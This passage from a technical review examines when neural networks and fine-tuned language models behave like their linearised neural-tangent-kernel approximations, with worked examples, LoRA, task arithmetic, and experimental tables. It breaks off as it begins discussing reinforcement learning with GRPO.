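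The method worked less well when Tran and colleagues retrained the whole model from new random weights. Matched models then had no barrier on small datasets, but barriers remained on ImageNet and on three larger text datasets, even after the team tried many head orders and random seeds. A better matching might still remove these barriers, since nobody has fully described the symmetries of a whole transformer and there is no general way to check that a matching is the best one. For now, the evidence for straight low-loss lines between large language models comes from models with a common starting point.

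One could avoid matching by giving each neuron a fixed role, so that the same feature appears in the same place in every run. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks designed to do this by fixing some of the weights. If the fixed weights differ from neuron to neuron, swapping two neurons changes the function, so these networks formally have no permutation symmetry.

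This was often not enough. When the fixed weights were all zero, independently trained networks still had high barriers between them, and matching reduced these about as much as in ordinary networks. This is because real inputs are highly redundant. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so different neurons can still take on the same role.

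Large random fixed weights worked better because they meant a neuron needed much smaller weights for some roles than for others. The effect also depended on the data. In networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, accuracy at the midpoint fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in only two dimensions, but by 6.1 points when it varied in 32. However, Bürgin and colleagues show that if the fixed weights dominate, the network stays close to its random starting features and cannot learn some functions well.

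## When does a network behave like its own linear approximation?

Networks that stay close to their random starting features, like those with dominant fixed weights in the previous section, are close to the linear regime, where one can solve the whole training run analytically. Many theorems about neural networks hold only in this regime, so it matters whether real networks are in it.

### The equations of training

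Take training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct answers y₁, …, yₙ, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. Under gradient flow, each example pushes the weights along the gradient of its own output, in proportion to its error:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

When the weights move by dθ, the output for any input x changes by ∇f(x)·dθ. Putting the first equation into the second gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

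K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. If K(x, xᵢ) is large, correcting the error on xᵢ also changes the output for x a lot.

This equation is exact for any smooth network, but K depends on the weights, so it changes during training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the derivation takes three lines, but that the kernel looks hopeless to work with because it also depends on the random initialization and, for the largest models, is a sum over trillions of weights.

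The linearised model removes the last difficulty, because its K keeps its starting value. The vector f of outputs on the training inputs then follows

f(t) = y + e^(−Kt) (f(0) − y)

where K is now the n by n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of errors across the examples. The part of the error that follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt), independently of the other patterns. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give matching formulas for the weights and for the outputs on new inputs.

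### An example with two training points

Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero. Its output is w₁ + w₂ for the first training input, w₂ + w₃ for the second, and w₂ for a third input outside the training set. The gradients for the two training inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the kernel matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.

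Let the correct answers be 3 and 1. As a vector, (3, 1) is 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), so the outputs are

f₁ = 2(1 − e^(−3t)) + (1 − e^(−t))

f₂ = 2(1 − e^(−3t)) − (1 − e^(−t))

| Time t | First output (target 3) | Second output (target 1) | Output for the unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |

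The model learns what the two answers have in common before it learns how they differ, so the second output overshoots its target and then comes back. At t = 1, only 5% of the common part of the error remains, compared with 37% of the difference. Jacot and colleagues see this as a reason to stop training early, because the patterns learned slowly contribute to overfitting.

The weights (3, 0, 1) would also fit both answers and give 0 for the unseen input. Gradient flow instead ends at (1.67, 1.33, −0.33), the solution closest to the start.

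### Why wide networks are nearly linear

Jacot and colleagues proved that as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, its kernel at random initialization approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of its initial weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant during training.

A rough calculation for a network with one hidden layer shows why. The layer has n neurons, and the network's output is the sum of their contributions divided by √n. The starting weights have a typical size of 1.

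1. The gradient of the output for each weight is about 1/√n. The kernel adds up about n products of such gradients, so it is about 1.
2. While the network fits the data, each weight moves by about 1/√n.
3. These small movements work together. The output changes by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n), or 1.
4. The gradients depend on weights that have moved by only 1/√n, so they change by a fraction of about 1/√n.

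With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01 and the gradients change by about 1%, but the output still changes by about 1.

For squared error, Lee and colleagues proved that the outputs of a network of large width n and its linearised model differ by at most about 1/√n throughout training. This result requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the sum of the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the example with two training points, that limit would be 0.5.

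They then compared real networks with their linearised versions. One network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, was trained on 256 images to tell horses from planes. The formulas closely predicted its outputs, loss and even individual weights. A wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer also stayed close to its linearised version when both were trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

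The gap between a network and its linearised version shrank with width and grew with the number of training examples. It could become much larger late in training with cross-entropy loss, under which some of the network's scores keep growing instead of settling at a target.

Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the linear regime, although they accepted that some layers of modern networks may be far from it. They used learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, so their experiments don't show that the same networks would stay linear at the higher rates people often use.

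### Output scale has the same effect without width

A network with only two weights can be in the linear regime. Suppose we take the earlier network with output ab, subtract the output's starting value, and multiply the result by a constant α. If both weights start at 1, the new output is α(ab − 1), which starts at zero. If the target is 1, training has to bring ab to 1 + 1/α.

| Multiplier α | Final value of each weight | Growth of the gradient | True output at the linearised model's solution |
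|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% | 1.025 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 1.0025 |

When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to reach the target, and the gradient has no time to change. Chizat and colleagues turned this into a general condition, which is that the outputs must change a lot before their gradients do. For squared error, training is lazy if

κ = (distance from the outputs to the targets) × (curvature of the outputs) / (size of the output gradients)²

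is much smaller than 1 at the start. The curvature is the size of the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the two-weight network, κ is 1/(2α). The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large κ could still turn out to be lazy.

Width can affect how far each weight must move during training, depending on how the network scales its output. In a wide network, the neurons' random starting contributions mostly cancel, while the changes that training makes add up. If the network divides the sum by √n, where n is the width, small changes to each weight are enough to change the output. If it divides by n, each weight has to move by an amount comparable to its own size, however wide the network is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case the rich or feature-learning regime, in which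 the hidden neurons change what they respond to.

To illustrate the difference, they repeated an experiment from Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to copy one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

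Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with lazy training, using a multiplier of ten million. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Two other linear methods, whose features do not come from training a network, reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

Linearised networks can do better than these results. The two lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images right, so they were far from solving their own linear equations. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which means some eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding parts of the error would take extremely long to disappear. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%.

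### How fast the kernel changes in a real network

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of a ResNet-20 as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the distance between kernel matrices from different times as 1 minus the cosine between them. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then more slowly at a roughly constant speed. They saw the same pattern with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate was not the cause. The slowdown came at about the time that loss barriers between copies of the network disappeared.

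They measured how fast the kernel changed over intervals of 0.4 epochs. This measurement alone cannot distinguish steady change from jitter, but a second experiment shows that the kernel was improving. They trained the network normally up to a certain epoch, linearised it there, and then trained only the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs instead of at the start reduced the error by a factor of at least three. Linearising between epochs 30 and 90 gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training. They stopped each linear model at its lowest test error, which slightly favours these models.

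A fixed kernel can therefore classify these images well, but the network first has to learn that kernel from the data. Most of the improvement comes in the first 2% of training.

Fort and colleagues also checked whether large steps caused the difference. They continued ordinary training with the learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.001, and compared the result with linearised training from the same epoch. Ordinary training still gave a lower error when both runs started in the first few epochs, so small steps alone do not put this network in the linear regime. The two gave similar results when started from later epochs.

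In a wide ResNet, putting the linear model's learned weights back into the original network did not improve the network's accuracy at all, even though the linear model had become more accurate. So a linear model built on a partly trained network can work well even when the network doesn't behave linearly over the same change in weights.

### Is training just solving one set of linear equations?

*Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, argues that it nearly is. Each training example gives an equation, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ. In a large network the weights move very little, so one can replace each f with its first-order expansion around the starting weights. Training then amounts to solving

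∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)·Δθ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀) for every i

On this view, which the author presents with limited confidence, training selects a function from the set that the linear expansion can produce. This contradicts a popular reading of the lottery ticket hypothesis, in which training strengthens a subnetwork that already works at the start.

Solving these equations takes more than one gradient step. In the example with three weights, the first step moves along (3, 4, 1), but the solution is (1.67, 1.33, −0.33), so a single step of any size would miss it. The author compares the whole run to a single step of Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account.

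Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the real equations have a solution close to that of the linear ones if the gradients change slowly enough over the distance the weights have to move. For the network α(ab − 1), this condition holds when α is at least 2. They also note that, for large networks in general, the existence of a perfect fit close to almost any starting point is still a conjecture.

A commenter on the post proposed testing this directly by solving the linear equations at the random start and checking whether the result is as good as ordinary training. Experiments by Chizat and colleagues and by Fort and colleagues come close to this test, and the linearised image classifiers did much worse than ordinarily trained ones. The argument works better from a later starting point, but reaching that point requires training the network first. In a discussion of *Exploring the Lottery Ticket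 Hypothesis*, another commenter doubted that the claim applies to the latest language models.

The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that the linear regime leaves out what makes networks useful. If the hidden neurons don't change, any neuron that detects cars must already exist in the randomly initialized network, which is very unlikely. The network also can't carry much over to a new task, because training on the first task changes the starting point for the second but not the kernel. Learning about eyes in the first task would help with the second only if eyes were related to the answers in the same way in both.

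A defender of the linear view replied that useful features may be combinations of many neurons rather than single neurons, and that some combinations do change. The proof by Jacot and colleagues supports part of this. Each neuron changes less as the network widens, but the combined change remains significant. In the example with 10,000 neurons, changes of 0.01 in each neuron can add up to a change of 1 in the output. This answers the point about single neurons but not the one about transfer, because the kernel stays the same.

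The mathematics is also in dispute. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can keep evolving in very wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, which are usually considered lazy. Its experiment uses a two-layer ReLU network trained on part of a text dataset. Even if this is right, it does not put ordinary networks in the linear regime, because the first-order expansion requires a constant kernel.

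### Learning outside the linear regime

Learning features can greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs. Suppose the correct answer is the square of a weighted sum of 1,000 input numbers. A network that adapts its features can look for the 1,000 weights, whereas a kernel that treats all directions alike has to estimate 500,500 coefficients, one for each square and pairwise product of the inputs. In their final lecture, Misiakiewicz and Montanari discuss functions of a single weighted sum as a case in which lazy training fails. Simon and colleagues report that predictions from linearised models often overestimate how much data networks need.

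An ability that looks sophisticated does not prove that a network has learned features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied models that must infer a rule from examples in their input. Each input contained several pairs of numbers and answers generated by a hidden linear rule, plus one question. In one setting, the training data used only 16 rules.

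Turnbull and Simon's model had a fixed kernel, so it could not learn features. With little training data it learned the average of the 16 rules, and with more it could apply rules it had never seen. Their theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training inputs. It predicts that with far more data the model will use the nearest of the 16 rules and do worse on new ones. As in the example with two training points, the model learns the components with large eigenvalues first. The researchers add that feature learning would still make the task more efficient.

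*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) uses a solvable model to study how a network leaves the linear regime. Depending on how the model's terms scale with its size, the kernel either stays constant during training or changes on the same timescale as the loss.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) examines networks that start to perform well on new data long after they have fitted their training data. It attributes the delay to weight decay, which slowly changes the kernel after the network has fitted the data. A network can therefore look lazy when its training loss levels off and still learn features later. The predicted delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the delay. If weight decay is too strong, the network fails to fit the data or its features stop growing.

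For transformers, existing theory mainly covers the nearly lazy case. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives how the error falls as computing power grows, assuming that the kernel stays close to its starting value. If the kernel adapts to the task, the error may fall faster than the formula predicts. Extending the theory to that case would require an equation for how the kernel evolves, a description of the functions the final kernel can represent, and a way to bound the error on new data while the kernel changes.

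## Does fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

Fine-tuning is more likely to stay in the linear regime than training from random weights is, but it doesn't always. Whether it does depends on how close the pretrained model is to solving the task, and on choices such as the prompt and the learning rate.

### Why a pretrained start should help

Fort and colleagues found that linearised image classifiers worked well only if the network had first trained for a while. A pretrained network has been trained much further, so the gradients of its outputs already reflect useful features of the data. A linear model only has to combine these gradients in the right proportions.

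A pretrained model may also start close to the right answers, which lowers κ in the previous section's condition for lazy training. If the network with output ab starts at (1, 1) and has to raise its output from 1 to 1.1, κ is 0.05. The linearised model's solution is (1.05, 1.05), where the true output is 1.1025. If the network instead starts at (0.1, 0.1) and has to reach an output of 1, κ is 49.5. The linearised model's solution is then (5.05, 5.05), where the true output is 25.5.

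Fine-tuning usually changes the weights by a small fraction of their size, often less than 0.3% in language models. This makes the linear regime more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the output gradients can change a lot over a short distance if the outputs are strongly curved functions of the weights.

### Prompts and a few examples

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tests whether fine-tuning stays in the linear regime, which the paper calls kernel behaviour.

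They used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model trained to fill in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They rephrased each task as predicting a missing word. For a film review, for example, they could add "It was" followed by a blank, and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a linear model based on the kernel at the pretrained weights. The table shows the percent accuracy on some of the tasks when fine-tuning used plain SGD.

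| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Entailment, two classes (RTE) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Entailment, three classes (SNLI) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
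| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues count a task as solved if the kernel reaches 90% of fine-tuning's performance, and report that it solved 12 of the 14 tasks. With plain SGD, however, the kernel's average accuracy falls below that level at both sample sizes on three tasks: TREC, SNLI and the similar entailment task MNLI.

A kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning solves it in a different way, so the study also put the fine-tuned weights into the first-order expansion and measured how much the kernel had changed. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, but the thresholds were lenient. The expansion only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel's entries could move an average relative distance of up to 2 from their starting values, where doubling every entry would give only 1.

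On tasks where the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points without one. Without a prompt, the model needs a new output layer for each task. To explain this, Malladi and colleagues prove that if a pretrained model could already solve the prompted task as its width goes to infinity, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in that limit, because little is left to change.

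They suggest that the failures came from poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, and in SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences often made the text ungrammatical. But poor prompts don't fully explain the results, because the pretrained model was well above chance on SNLI and MNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on RTE, where the kernel did well.

A large learning rate can also take fine-tuning out of the linear regime. The kernel solved AG News, a news topic classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour on it. Malladi and colleagues think a very small learning rate would have kept the run in the regime, but a larger one gave the best accuracy.

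*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) extended the comparison to training sets of 1 to 1,000 examples. Across these sizes, the kernel's accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with that of prompted fine-tuning. Two accuracies that both rise with more data would correlate strongly anyway, so the small gap between them is better evidence that they agree.

### LoRA in the kernel view

LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A. B starts with random numbers and A with zeros, so BA is zero at first. Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the original weight matrix W. The gradient for A is then BᵀG(x), and the gradient for B is zero because A is zero. LoRA's initial kernel is therefore the inner product of BᵀG(x) and BᵀG(x′), which are random projections of the gradients that full fine-tuning would use.

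Random projections roughly preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. For a single weight matrix at rank 16, the typical random error in a diagonal entry K(x, x) is at most √(2/16), or about 35%. The errors in different matrices are independent, so with 24 matrices that contribute equally, the error in their sum falls to about 7%.

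The theorem helps to explain LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is in the linear regime. LoRA is also nonlinear in its own parameters, because BA is a product of two trained matrices. Once A has moved away from zero, B begins to move too.

### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates

If fine-tuning were linear, one could combine models by simple arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues introduced such a method, called task arithmetic. They subtract the pretrained weights θ₀ from the weights θₜ after fine-tuning on task t to get a task vector τₜ = θₜ − θ₀. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights can produce one model that does all the tasks, and subtracting a task vector can make the model forget that task.

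Linearity alone would not be enough for this to work. The earlier linear model has three weights, which start at zero, and outputs w₁ + w₂ on the first input and w₂ + w₃ on the second. Training only on the first input, with target 3, gives the weights (1.5, 1.5, 0). Training only on the second, with target 1, gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). Adding the two updates gives outputs of 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 3 and 1, because each update changes w₂, which both tasks use.

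In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether the linear regime explains task arithmetic in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image classification tasks, including car models, satellite photos and traffic signs. They then applied the resulting task vectors to the linearised model. In a third version, they trained the linearised model itself.

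The table gives average accuracies in percent for the smallest and largest models tested. "Added" is the accuracy over all eight tasks after adding all the task vectors. "Subtracted" is the accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector while keeping about 95% of the original accuracy on ImageNet. Lower is better for "Subtracted".

| Version | Added, smallest | Added, largest | Subtracted, smallest | Subtracted, largest |
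|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised model | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Training the linearised model | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was not in the linear regime. If it had been, the ordinary task vectors would have worked about equally well in the network and in its linearised version, but they did much worse in the linearised version, even on single tasks. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also report accuracies as a share of each version's single-task accuracy, which implies single-task averages of roughly 93% for the smallest network and 70% for its linearised version. For the largest model, the figures are roughly 96% and 84%, so it seems to have stayed closer to the linear regime.

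Training the linearised model directly recovered most of this loss, with a single-task average of roughly 90% for the smallest model. The linearised model can therefore learn the tasks well, but with different weights from those that ordinary fine-tuning produces. Its task vectors also combined better than ordinary ones, although the advantage shrank with larger models.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain task arithmetic by a property they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector changes the outputs only for inputs from its own task, so adding one task's vector does not harm performance on another. The outputs may still change nonlinearly along each vector. They measured this property by counting how often a model's predictions for one task changed when they added the vector for another. Such changes were rare near the pretrained weights but became more common when the vectors were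 scaled beyond their original length. The linearised models had fewer such changes, which fits their better results.

Weight disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. The smallest model, when fine-tuned from random weights, reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on single tasks, but adding the task vectors together reduced this to 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network. The linearised version fell from 27.8% to 3.8%, even though its outputs were exactly linear in the weights.

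### Forcing the weights to stay close

One can also push a run into the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values with strength λ. It applies only when this pull would not raise the original loss.

Let E be the size of the initial error, S the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, and C the fastest rate at which the output gradients can change. For squared error and a constant λ, they prove that after time t

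distance from the pretrained weights ≤ 2SE·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

gap between the outputs of the network and the linearised model ≤ 2S²E·(4CE/λ + 1)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

The bound on the distance levels off at 2SE/λ, whereas without the penalty it would keep growing with time. The bound on the gap never levels off, and a stronger penalty doesn't always tighten it. If S, C and E are all 1, then at t = 1 the bound on the gap falls from 4 with almost no penalty to 2 with an extremely strong one, but at t = 0.1 it rises from 0.04 to 0.2. A very strong penalty can loosen the bound because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty, so the penalty restrains only the network.

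The experiments used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with LoRA and AdamW. The table shows results for SST-2 and for CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
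| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting values, and it reduced accuracy only slightly until it became very strong. Its effect on the gap was less regular. On SST-2, moderate penalties gave a larger gap than no penalty, although the weights moved much less. These measurements are single snapshots of training, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

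The paper's title is stronger than this design can support, because the penalty helps create the linearity that the theory relies on. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only penalised fine-tuning and leaves open how close ordinary fine-tuning is to its linearised model.

### Predicting performance from the kernel

If a run is in the linear regime, the kernel at the pretrained weights contains information about how training will go. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues summarise it by its condition number,

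(largest eigenvalue + σ) / (smallest eigenvalue + σ)

where σ is a small constant, set to 0.0001. A high condition number means that the linearised model learns some patterns much more slowly than others. They calculated it from only 32 training examples per task. This took 245 seconds for a large set of Yelp reviews, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

They compared four tasks (CoLA, SST-2, Yelp and IMDb film reviews) and four choices of which weight matrices to train. Tasks with higher condition numbers generally had lower accuracy after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two across the four tasks, calculated from the published figures, was −1 for three of the choices and −0.8 for the fourth. In smaller tests with generative models, the correlation was −1 for GPT-2 on three tasks and −0.8 for OPT-125M on four.

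These correlations come from the same few tasks, which also differ in many other ways, such as difficulty. A practitioner would more often want to know which weights to train for a given task, and the condition number helped little with that. For IMDb, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across the four choices of weights, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that σ should change with the number and type of trained weights, which would make such comparisons fairer, but they leave this to future work.

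The supporting theorem is also weak in practice. It bounds the linearised model's training error between a constant times (σ/(σ + largest eigenvalue))² and the same constant times (σ/(σ + smallest eigenvalue))². In one of the paper's examples, the largest eigenvalue is 0.003 and the smallest is 0.000002, so the error could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96% of that constant. The smallest eigenvalue is usually close to zero, so the condition number mostly reflects the largest one. A larger top eigenvalue reduces the theorem's lower bound on the error, but in the experiments it was associated with worse performance.

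### Training the output layer first

A common alternative to a prompt is to add a new output layer, train it alone, and then train the whole model. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, used the kernel to study why this works well. Let φ(x) be the features that the pretrained model computes, and V the weights of the output layer. The kernel is then the sum of two parts:

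- φ(x)·φ(x′) + 1 for each class, which comes from changes in the output layer
- V(∂φ(x)/∂θ)(∂φ(x′)/∂θ)ᵀVᵀ, which comes from changes in the features

V appears twice in the second part, but only once in the formula for how much the features change. If V triples, the same errors change the features three times as much, which changes the outputs nine times as much. The features therefore move only a third as far for a given change in the outputs. A large V acts like the output multiplier α from the previous section.

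Training the output layer alone makes V grow, because raising the scores of the correct classes keeps reducing the cross-entropy loss. This training also leaves smaller errors for the second stage to correct. Both effects keep the features closer to their pretrained state, which Tomihari and Sato confirmed in a transformer on several language tasks. A large V can make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, but rescaling the scores afterwards corrects this.

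Training the output layer first isn't always enough to reach the linear regime. Malladi and colleagues also trained it first in their experiments without a prompt, and the kernel still trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between lazy training and feature learning. A network's position on it depends on the absolute and relative sizes of the starting weights in different layers. Fine-tuning can therefore be partly in the linear regime, which may be why lenient and strict tests give different results.

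### Tests on larger generative models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, measured how well a first-order expansion predicts the outputs of twelve language models, including Llama-3-8B. They first trained each model on all the tasks together, then fine-tuned it on random subsets. When the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25% of their norm, the squared error of the prediction was mostly between 0.001% and 0.5% of the squared output.

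The relative squared error is measured against the size of the output, not against how much fine-tuning changed it. Suppose an output starts at 10 and fine-tuning raises it to 10.1. A prediction that nothing changes would have a relative squared error of only 0.0001. A linear model can therefore have a small error of this kind and still miss the whole effect of fine-tuning.

Later work from the same group tested larger models but has the same limitation. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports errors below 1% of the output for models with up to 34 billion weights, or below 3% when the pretrained weights are stored at low precision. The group also used the linear model to estimate accuracy after fine-tuning on different combinations of datasets. The estimates took 105 times less computation and were within 5% of the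 true accuracy, but their correlation with it was at most 0.6. Many combinations probably led to similar accuracies, so the estimates could be close without ranking the combinations well. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports average errors of 0.4% to 2.4% in four settings, including image classification and reinforcement learning.

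*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured the kernel itself while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to classify the sentiment of financial texts. The cosine similarity between the kernel matrix before training and the one during training stayed between about 0.998 and 0.999 for 50 epochs, at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.02.

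The cosine can stay this high even when the kernel changes in important ways. Suppose all the entries of a kernel matrix lie within 3% of a common value, and these small differences distinguish the classes. Training could replace the differences with an unrelated pattern and the cosine would still be 0.999. Subtracting each matrix's average entry before computing the cosine would give a stricter test.

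*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tests linearity directly by comparing the predicted change in an output with the actual change. For 100 factual statements, the experiment moved the weights of one layer of Qwen3-4B along the gradient of the correct word's score. The predictions were accurate for steps of length up to 0.01 and failed for very large ones. This establishes linearity only in a small neighbourhood of the starting weights, whereas a whole fine-tuning run takes many steps in many layers.

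*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also reports experimental support for lazy training in LLaMA-3-8B. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that a pretrained attention network has an accurate linear approximation during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular language model is that wide.

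### How to tell whether a run is in the regime

Fine-tuning is more likely to stay in the linear regime if the pretrained model already does fairly well on the task with a natural prompt. The results on SNLI and RTE show that this does not always hold, since a model can do well with a prompt and then leave the regime, or do poorly and stay in it. The distance the weights move is also unreliable on its own. In the SST-2 experiment with the penalty, the gap to the linearised model was larger at a distance of 0.52 than at 2.52.

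A better test is possible once the run has finished. Let Δθ be the total change in the weights. For a set of new inputs, one calculates

|f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) − f(x; θ₀) − ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ| / |f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) − f(x; θ₀)|

This is the share of the change in the output that the linear model gets wrong. For the ab network, the share is 2% when training raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and 82% when it moves the weights from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1). Standard software can calculate the gradient term with a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network. Measuring the accuracy of the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did, is also useful, because small errors in the outputs can change many predictions if the classes have similar scores.

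An even simpler check, which needs no gradients, is to apply only half of Δθ and see whether the outputs change by half as much. In the two ab examples, they change by 49% and 30% of the full amount. A run that fails this check is not in the linear regime, but a nonlinear run can also pass, since a curve can bend one way and then the other and still go through the halfway point.

Training the linearised model and comparing its accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning tests whether the pretrained features are good enough for the task, not whether fine-tuning stays linear. CLIP's features were nearly good enough, although its ordinary fine-tuning was far from linear. All these checks apply to a single run, so changing the prompt, data or learning rate calls for a new check.

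## Why is reinforcement learning of language models so close to linear, and how far can it be extrapolated?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a language model's weights only slightly, and three studies report that the weights follow a nearly straight path. They seem to drift more steadily than in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although part of the reported straightness would appear even in a random walk. Models extrapolated from early training can match fully trained ones on mathematics tests, even when their weights are far from those that real training reaches.

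### How GRPO changes the weights

Most of the runs in these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

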